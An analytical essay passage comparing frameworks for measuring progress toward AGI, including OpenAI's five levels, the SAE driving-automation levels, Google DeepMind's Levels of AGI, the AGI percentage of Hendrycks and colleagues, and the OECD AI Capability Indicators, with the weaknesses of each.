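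Windows Central also mentions a leaked document that tied AGI to a system able to generate up to $100 billion in profit. Accountants can verify profit, so this criterion is much clearer than anything in the five levels. It is a poor measure of general intelligence, though, because profit also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity, and a brilliant system would fail if its owners gave it away. A narrow system might pass if it sold advertising very well.

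The levels then became part of the dispute. In June 2025, Wired reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations* that OpenAI had drafted but not published a paper called *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*. According to Wired's sources, detailed statements about levels could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back because of Microsoft. Either way, the dispute shows that a precise scale can work against the company that publishes it. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, though the panel would still need a definition to apply.

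### Which level has OpenAI reached?

In September 2024, two months after the staff meeting, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved to Level 2 and that Level 3 would follow fairly quickly.

OpenAI did have some evidence for Level 2. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it reported that o1 had outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. It cautioned that this didn't make o1 more capable than someone with a doctorate in every respect. The result fits the Level 2 description quite well, but OpenAI had not announced beforehand that GPQA Diamond would determine whether a model had reached that level, and a different test could have given a different answer.

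Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* follows the order of the next two levels without using their numbers. He wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025 and that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026.

Others had made forecasts when the levels first appeared. According to The Decoder, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, expected doctorate-level AI within a year and a half. Judged by its GPQA result, o1 reached that level within months. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, did not expect reliable agents before GPT-6. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but scoring Suleyman's forecast requires knowing how often an agent can fail and still count as reliable.

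### Innovators before dependable agents

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a system can come close to being an innovator (Level 4) before it is a dependable agent (Level 3), so the levels may not have to come in order. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if a good share of those fail, a system that produces hundreds of new results comes close to Level 4 in mathematics.

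Bloomberg's description of Level 3 calls for several days of work, and OpenAI's agents were less impressive. Help Net Security reported in September, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed less than half of the successful tasks unaided, and the share would be lower if failed tasks were counted.

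The comparison has weaknesses. The mathematics came from an unreleased model, which may not be the one that ran the agent tasks, and an intervention could be anything from a one-word reply to a rescue. Proofs also suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check the result and the system can easily try again, while an agent that books the wrong flight may not get a second attempt. But that difference is a reason to expect the two abilities to develop separately, which makes the problem worse for a ladder that puts one above the other.

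The ladder has done rather well if its order is read as the order in which abilities first appear. Chatbots came first, followed by o1 in 2024, the first widely used agents in 2025 and many new mathematical results in 2026. Goldman had thought it just as likely that OpenAI would suddenly skip a level or two. But OpenAI's executives knew what their researchers were working on when they wrote the list, and they had a large say in what the company built next. The list was partly a plan, so its success is only modest evidence that AI in general must develop in this order.

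### Research milestones with dates

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

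It is easier to hold OpenAI to these goals than to the five levels, because the goals have deadlines and the definition of the intern specifies the kind of work, its length and who is in charge. The scenario *AI 2027* also builds its timeline from milestones in AI research. Someone who cares about how fast AI can improve itself will learn more from such milestones than from whether a system counts as an "Innovator".

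Still, OpenAI set the goal, measured the result and announced it. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to see the tasks, the success rate and the amount of human help. The amount of help matters most, because "under human direction" could cover a researcher who sets a task and reads the result three days later, or one who corrects the system every hour. The figure for interventions in four-to-eight-hour tasks suggests that a lot of help was still common. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the definition never required the intern to work alone.

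OpenAI has given a date for the researcher, March 2028, but no equally clear description. The researcher would presumably choose its own questions as well as answer them, because OpenAI stresses that people still set the intern's priorities. Unless the company settles this before the deadline, well-informed people could disagree about whether the same system fulfills the forecast.

### The case for loose ladders

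A ladder that is too vague to measure anything can still be useful. Five short labels are easy to remember, and an investor or a minister who has never heard of the GPQA benchmark can understand that a chatbot answers questions while an agent does things. TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models* welcomed OpenAI's levels as a framework for the company's internal use that might become a standard for comparing other developers' models. Other developers would need a way to apply the framework before it could become a standard.

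Vague levels also have advantages early on. In 2024 nobody knew what agents would be good at, and an exact test might have rewarded the wrong skill for years. The levels can be made more precise later, as thermometers were, so OpenAI was sensible to call them a work in progress and invite comments.

The thermometer improved because people published their readings and compared instruments. A company that revises its levels in private can also make them easier to reach without readers being able to tell. Numbering the versions would largely prevent this, because a claim to have reached "Level 3, July 2024 version" would still mean that a system can do several days of work on a user's behalf, even if a later version defined Level 3 differently.

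## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and the driving levels behind them

Google DeepMind's ladder uses comparisons with people instead of one-line labels like OpenAI's. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) modelled it on the levels of driving automation, which they credit with allowing clear discussion of policy and progress in self-driving cars. The paper first appeared in 2023, almost ten years after the driving levels, so the driving levels have a longer record of use, including predictions of when cars would reach them.

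### Six levels of driving

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for vehicles, issued the levels in January 2014 as standard J3016. Each level divides the work of driving between a person and a machine. The table is based on SAE's *Automated Driving*, a two-page summary of the standard.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over in difficulty | Conditions |
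|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Person | Person | Person | – |
| 1. Driver assistance | Shared | Person | Person | Some |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Person | Person | Some |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | Some |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Some |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | All that a human driver could manage |

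The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can steer, speed up and brake on a motorway, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over promptly when alerted. At Level 4 the car handles the situation even if nobody responds, but it still works only in certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains this term as when and where a feature should work. Level 5 has no such restriction.

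SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021 revision) assigns levels to whichever feature is switched on, not to the car. The same car could be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 an hour later. The level also depends on what the design expects of the person, not on what the person does, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control (Level 1) still counts as the driver. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment.

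These definitions are much easier to apply than OpenAI's. To place a feature, one needs to know who has to watch the road, who has to take over and where the feature works. But the levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes five rides in San Francisco, three with Waymo and one each with Zoox and Tesla. All five were close to flawless, even though the Tesla had a safety driver behind the wheel and the Zoox could go only to a dozen or so hand-picked destinations. A passenger can therefore learn little about a system's level from a smooth ride.

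SAE also had to keep improving the wording. Brooke and Visnic's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and terms for remote support among the main changes of 2021. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), the standard first gave engineers a common vocabulary and only later expanded to cover the human roles.

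The 2014 summary describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", but governments still found them useful. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* reported that the US Department of Transportation used them in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, and called J3016 the de facto global standard. A regulator can learn from a level who is supposed to be driving, but not whether the car is safe or legal. For example, US rules generally require a foot-operated brake pedal, whatever the car's level. According to *Tesla*, a report in the Austrian magazine trend, a manufacturer can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles without a steering wheel and pedals. Instead of applying for one, Tesla certified that its Cybercab met the rules, which led to a dispute with the safety regulator.

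### Forecasts that missed

In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none had done so by then. In April 2019, he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. Seven years later, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, Tesla's robotaxis served parts of six US metropolitan areas, and those in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried safety drivers.

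Ford made a more exact forecast in August 2016. It planned to have a Level 4 car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. The forecast specified a year, a type of service and a J3016 level, so anyone could see at the end of 2021 that it had failed. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system.

Waymo had shown that Level 4 was possible by opening a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. J3016 made Ford's forecast easy to check, but it didn't indicate how long the engineering would take or how long Ford would keep paying for it. These three forecasts also came from companies that wanted to impress customers and investors, so they are not a fair sample of predictions about self-driving cars.

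Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a new date in October 2026, saying that customers' cars might drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside Tesla's own robotaxi zones. That is a much smaller promise than a car that can drive anywhere. Tesla has also told owners who bought its self-driving package for cars with an older computer that their hardware can't support unsupervised driving.

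### Driverless services in 2026

Waymo is far ahead. Hong reported on 30 October that it operated in 15 US cities (*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Waymo had announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a driverless ride (*From the road*, 2026). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's analysis of figures from the state regulator (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger.

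By July, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Understanding Robots. Tesla's total that month was 380,000 miles, about a seven-hundredth of Waymo's, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By the end of September, Tesla's total had risen to nearly 2 million miles. The two records also cover different kinds of driving, since Tesla's driverless cars mainly use slow streets and mostly avoid highways.

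Waymo's own forecasts also look too optimistic. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying early in 2026 that the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. Weekly rides passed 400,000 in February, and trend later put the figure at more than 500,000. In February, when Waymo operated in six metropolitan areas, it also planned to expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. It had reached 15 cities by late October, which left much of the planned expansion for the last two months. Expansion depends on money as well as engineering, and the division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

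All of this growth took place within Level 4. A shuttle that drives itself around one campus and a robotaxi service in 15 cities are both at Level 4. A company could double its territory every year and stay at Level 4 until its cars could handle every road and all the weather that a human driver can. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is therefore much larger than the step from Level 1 to Level 2, which can consist of adding automatic steering to cruise control.

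The levels don't have to come in order either. *Automated Driving* states that they "imply no particular order of market introduction", and the two leading companies have taken different routes. Tesla sells driver assistance and hopes to improve it until nobody needs to supervise it. Waymo built a driverless service without first selling cars with Level 2 or Level 3 features. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls Tesla's kind of route a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in criticizing a competitor, but its taxis show that a company can skip the middle levels.

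### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted similar common terms for general AI. They began with nine existing definitions of AGI or related ideas and found problems with most of them. For example, OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which may leave out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make a million dollars within months, a test that might reward a system for pursuing profit at any cost. From this review they drew six principles:

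1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do.
2. Consider both how many tasks it can do and how well it does them.
3. Require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system could do even if nobody has put it to use. Otherwise a law against using it would stop it from being AGI.
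5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score.
6. Describe the stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in the grid in 2023 and describe their placement as approximate.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
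|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
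| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

The grid puts a brilliant specialist and a mediocre generalist in different cells, which solves the problem that IBM's ladder had with Deep Blue and ChatGPT. It also helps to explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues match Level 4 with OpenAI's charter definition, Level 2 with Legg's, and Level 1 with a 2023 claim that chatbots were already AGI. However, the name "Emerging AGI" can mislead, because many people would not call a system AGI if it did most things only slightly better than an unskilled person, and headline writers can easily drop the word "Emerging".

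A general system is rated at the highest level it meets on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The researchers recommended that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks, which would give users more information than the overall rating does.

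The percentiles rank the levels but don't show how far apart they are. If skill at a task follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, and the 99th is another 1.04 above that. The distance from there to the Superhuman level, which requires outperforming everyone, depends on how many people have the skill. The best of a thousand people would typically be about 0.9 standard deviations above the 99th percentile, and the best of a million about 2.5. Superhuman performance is therefore a much higher bar in a popular activity than in a rare one.

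### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale to rank how much freedom people give an AI. This scale is closer to J3016 than the grid is because, like J3016, it describes how a person and a machine share the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | – |
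| 1. Tool | The person is in full control and automates minor parts | Translating a sign with an app | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Both coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
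| 5. Agent | The AI works on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, someone learning to drive would need a car without full automation. Separating capability from autonomy also makes it easier to identify where a danger comes from. At the Tool level, Morris and colleagues worry that people may lose skills they no longer practise. At the Agent level, they worry about an AI that pursues the wrong goals and about the concentration of power.

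The last column of the table contains predictions, and driverless taxis fit the one in the bottom row badly. A Waymo car is narrow AI, because it does one kind of task, but it drives without anyone at the wheel. Morris and colleagues themselves expect a Level 5 car to be narrow AI, so full autonomy evidently doesn't require general intelligence when the task is limited enough. This holds even if Waymo's cars don't count as fully autonomous because the passenger still chooses the destination and staff can help remotely.

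### Where would GPT-6 Astra go?

Morris and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025, renaming Level 4 but keeping the ratings from 2023. Anyone rating a newer system, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has to make several decisions that the paper leaves open.

The paper doesn't list the tasks to be tested. It proposes a broad collection that covers language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and that testers would keep adding to. It doesn't settle whether any tasks are compulsory, though learning is the obvious candidate. Many current systems learn only while their developers train them or within a single conversation. If Astra is like this, and lasting learning is compulsory, it might remain at Emerging however well it writes programs.

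The percentiles for each task refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so only people who are literate and fluent in English count for a test of English writing. It is less clear who counts for a mathematical proof. Astra would rank much higher among everyone who passed mathematics at school than among professional mathematicians. The group also changes with every task, so a system compared with lawyers, translators, accountants and programmers would be "Competent" by this rule if it reached the 50th percentile in each group, although no human is that good at so many things.

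The third gap is the meaning of "most". Imagine that testers agree on 100 tasks and on the people to compare Astra with. Suppose it reaches the 90th percentile on 55 tasks, falls between the 50th and 90th on 30, and falls below the 50th on the remaining 15. (These numbers are invented.) Its rating then depends on the share of tasks required:

| Share of tasks required | Tasks that meet it | Astra's rating |
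|---|---|---|
| More than half | 55 at the Expert level | Expert AGI |
| At least 80% | 85 at the Competent level or above | Competent AGI |
| At least 90% | Neither level has enough | Emerging AGI |

Morris and colleagues don't choose between these rules. In one place they require a system to pass "the majority" of the tests, but a little later they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. They call the right share an open research question.

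The reasons for the 2023 rating have clearly weakened. "Levels of AGI" named mathematics as one of two weak areas, and OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts suggest that the best systems are now above the Emerging level in that field. But strength in one field doesn't determine an overall level for Astra, and OpenAI's agents still needed frequent human help with longer tasks.

Morris and colleagues wrote openly that they were not proposing a benchmark, because the work was too complex and needed contributions from many organisations and disciplines. That is a fair reason not to rush, but until a benchmark exists, two careful people can place the same model two levels apart.

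### The cognitive framework of 2026

Google DeepMind took a step towards such a test in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris and Legg. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

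The procedure has three stages. First, testers give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions it can't have seen in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the AI outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten results, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) combines ten abilities into a single percentage.

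Two of the three gaps in the earlier paper now have answers, but the answers differ from what it suggested.

| | Levels of AGI | Cognitive framework |
|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | Realistic tasks that people value | Ten mental faculties |
| Comparison group | Adults who have the skill in question | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Requirement for matching the median person | 50th percentile on most tasks | Above the median on all ten faculties |

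The new comparison group makes the standard for specialist work easier to meet. Most adults who finished secondary school have never drafted a contract, so an AI could beat nearly all of them at it and still be worse than most lawyers. Requiring a system to pass on all ten faculties makes the standard stricter, since one bad result is enough to fail. A system could count as Competent under the old rules but not the new ones, or the other way round.

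The top of the new scale is also lower than it sounds. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, about ten people are above the 99th percentile, and possibly none of them is a research mathematician. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability and that even a 99th-percentile result on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

Another difficulty is deciding what to test. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. But if the system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures how much it remembers. They compare treating the result as a sign of better memory to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because she has a calculator.

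More fundamentally, Morris and colleagues warned in the 2023 paper that tests from human psychology may not measure the same thing in a machine and may have little to do with real work. Burnell and colleagues partly concede this. They see their tests as an addition to trials on real tasks, not a replacement, and say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice. Until then, the claim that a weak faculty will hold a system back is plausible but untested.

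So far, the framework has produced only profiles of three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and AI systems may have trained on the answers. Existing tests have large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to build the missing tests.

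### Order and dates

The performance levels are in order by definition, because anyone who beats 99% of a group also beats 90% of it, but a system may skip some of them. The overall rating depends on the tasks a system does badly, so it can stay the same for years while the system improves at everything else. If the system then improves at its weak tasks together, the rating might jump from Emerging to Expert. Morris and colleagues also expect uneven progress, and think the ability to learn new skills could speed it up considerably.

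"Levels of AGI" doesn't predict the order in which a system will gain particular skills, but it does explain why that order matters for safety. An AI that learned a great deal of chemical engineering before it learned to reason about ethics could be dangerous, and its overall level would not show the danger.

Neither paper gives a date for any level. Someone could still set one, as Ford did for Level 4, but a forecast based on measured progress would need several years of results from the same tests and comparable groups of people. The first real profile under the 2026 framework would provide only the first of those results.

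## Scales built on test scores: an AGI percentage and the OECD indicators

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework for testing AI systems, but it has no results for a real system yet. Two scales from 2025 do have such results. One turns test results into a percentage, with AGI at 100%. The other, the OECD indicators, rates AI on nine abilities, with five levels in each.

### Ten abilities from the study of people

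In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop the model.

The CHC model comes from factor analysis, in which psychologists give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at completing number series also tend to be good at picture puzzles, both tests may draw on the same ability. About a century of such studies led to a model with three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as learning to link two unrelated things. These are grouped into broad abilities, such as reasoning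 or visual processing. The top layer is a single general factor, included because people who do well in one broad area tend to do well in the others.

McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as smell, touch and bodily movement, because they wanted to measure the mind and not sensors or limbs. They arranged the rest into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

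### How a model earns its points

Each ability is divided into parts worth a fixed number of points. Science, for example, is worth two of the ten points for general knowledge. A model earns one point if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and both points if it is proficient in any two, so it can get full marks for science without knowing any chemistry. Getting the top grade in two Advanced Placement physics exams, which American school students take for university credit, counts as proficiency in physics.

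Some points are much harder to earn than others. Top grades in two physics exams earn one point, while a score of 4 out of 6 on essay questions from an American graduate admissions test earns three. The mathematics tasks stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already has full marks on them, so the hundreds of new mathematical results that OpenAI published in 2026 would add no points.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks, not a fixed dataset or an automatic test. Anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This lets the definition outlast any one benchmark, but two graders may reach different totals. The table shows the published results.

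| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding patterns, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 | Remembering sounds and images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up answers |
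| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning a scene |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search |
| **Total** | **27** | **57 or 58** | |

The paper's summary gives GPT-5 five points for working memory, for a total of 58%, but the detailed working-memory results add up to four, which makes the total 57%. The project's website uses 57%.

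In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models, although Epoch AI, a research organisation, kept adding newer ones to its own index of benchmark results. The missing scores mattered in September, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to GPT-6 Astra by posting "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, then classed Astra as AGI by Forrester's own criteria. In Forrester's account of the dispute, nobody cites an AGI percentage for Astra, although the percentage was supposed to settle this kind of argument.

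### The same average from different abilities

A system that scores 63% on each of the ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 70% on nine of them and zero on long-term memory storage. The second system is better at those nine but forgets whatever it learns on the job.

The arithmetic mean, the usual average, is the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product. The minimum is the lowest score.

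| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% on everything | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 70% on nine abilities, 0% on memory storage | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% on nine abilities, 1% on memory storage | 63.1% | 46% | 1% |

With the arithmetic mean, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The minimum prevents this but ignores progress in every ability except the weakest. The geometric mean is a compromise, but small changes near zero can affect it greatly. In the example, raising memory from zero by one percentage point raises the geometric mean from 0% to 46%.

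Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one can hold back the whole system. He uses a family of averages that includes all three:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores on the n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls further, the result moves towards the lowest score. Fourati averages Mₚ over p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24% instead of 58%, and GPT-4 7% instead of 27%.

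Fourati also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. One of its scores is zero, which would make the geometric mean 0%, so he replaces the zero with a millionth of full marks. The result depends on the replacement he picks, and a thousandth would give 31%. His 24% figure is much less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the match would have disappeared if the designers had made the puzzles easier or harder.

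I doubt that any one of these averages suits every purpose.

A firm looking for a long-term assistant would care whether the system remembers things from one day to the next, but someone who wants a letter translated needn't. The stricter averages also give odd results for people. An adult deaf from birth might score zero on auditory processing, and both the geometric mean and the minimum would then put that person's general intelligence at zero.

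Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. That is the right remedy, but people repeat the total. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott (2025) explain the ten scores carefully in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, but their subtitle describes AI as "already halfway to AGI".

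The choice of average matters less near the top of the scale. A model that scores above 95% overall has lost fewer than five points, so it must have earned more than half the marks on every ability.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A psychologist can learn something about a person's working memory by asking them to repeat seven digits, because people who can do this usually do well at other tasks that involve keeping information in mind. This inference relies on correlations among people, so it may not hold for a machine, which might repeat thousands of digits and still lose track of a conversation. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, and these results already look unlike those of any well-educated adult.

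Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also cite studies in which many AI capabilities rose with the amount of computing used in training. These results might point to something like a general factor in machines, but they don't show that the ten abilities below it are the same as in people.

Checking this by Cronbach and Meehl's method would require results from dozens of models on several tests of each ability. Two models aren't enough, because all the tests on which GPT-5 beat GPT-4 would correlate perfectly with one another.

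Some evidence suggests that the tests mix abilities, so a low score for reasoning may reflect poor vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, but score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the same problems as text. Models also do much worse on some abstract puzzles when the grid is larger but the logic is the same.

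Several abilities include tasks with images or sound, so a single weakness can lower a model's score on more than one of them. GPT-4 could handle neither images nor sound, and at least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained were for visual processing, auditory processing and working memory for images or mixed media. Some of the rise from 27% to 57% was therefore real progress in the kinds of input and output the model can handle, rather than in how well it thinks.

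Training on test questions can also distort the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accuse AI companies of sometimes inflating their results this way, and advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. They usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient for a point. This is sensible, since only about half of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence of construct validity. Mistakes in a benchmark matter most when the pass mark is strict. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a good model can still pass a threshold of 85%. But one reading task requires a model to make things up less than 1% of the time, and if the grader wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, even a model that never makes anything up will fail.

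Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from the CHC model but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so an AI without a body could reach only 50%, even with perfect cognitive scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scale with fixing the ten areas in advance, so nobody can drop memory from the list after a model fails at it. It also separates the CHC model, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from later decisions about adapting the tests, weighting them and certifying the results. Anyone who publishes a score should disclose those decisions, because the research behind the CHC model doesn't justify them.

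### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy, spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators to help policymakers compare AI with human abilities. It released a beta version on 3 June 2025. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the accompanying technical report, and another 25 reviewed them.

Seven of the nine indicators cover thinking and perception: language; creativity; problem solving; vision; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other two, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover the physical abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues left out. The OECD also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta version.

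Each domain has five levels, from very limited abilities at Level 1 to full human capacity at Level 5, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The levels in between go from narrow, specialised systems to more general ones. The OECD briefly describes what systems at each level can do "accurately and consistently", so a single impressive demonstration is not enough to place a system at a level. In this respect, the levels are an improvement on a label like "agents".

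Experts still have to judge which description fits. The OECD considers benchmark results alone a poor guide, because even AI researchers often can't tell how those results relate to real tasks. It also admits that the advanced levels often lack adequate tests. This makes the indicators hardest to apply at those levels, where a wrong rating could mislead governments most.

The order of the levels also depends on judgement. The OECD puts the capabilities that are hardest for AI at the top of each scale. If a system masters one of these before a capability lower on the scale, the experts will have to revise the scale or explain how to rate the system.

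The OECD avoids choosing an average by giving nine separate ratings, but anyone who uses them may still have to decide how to weigh them against each other. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD has since compared the indicators with what different occupations require, and treats occupations with smaller gaps as more exposed to AI. Suppose AI is one level short in vision for one job and one level short in social interaction for another. The two gaps look equal, but the levels only rank abilities, so one gap may take a year to close and the other twenty. The OECD stresses that it is measuring potential exposure and not predicting job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether firms adopt the technology.

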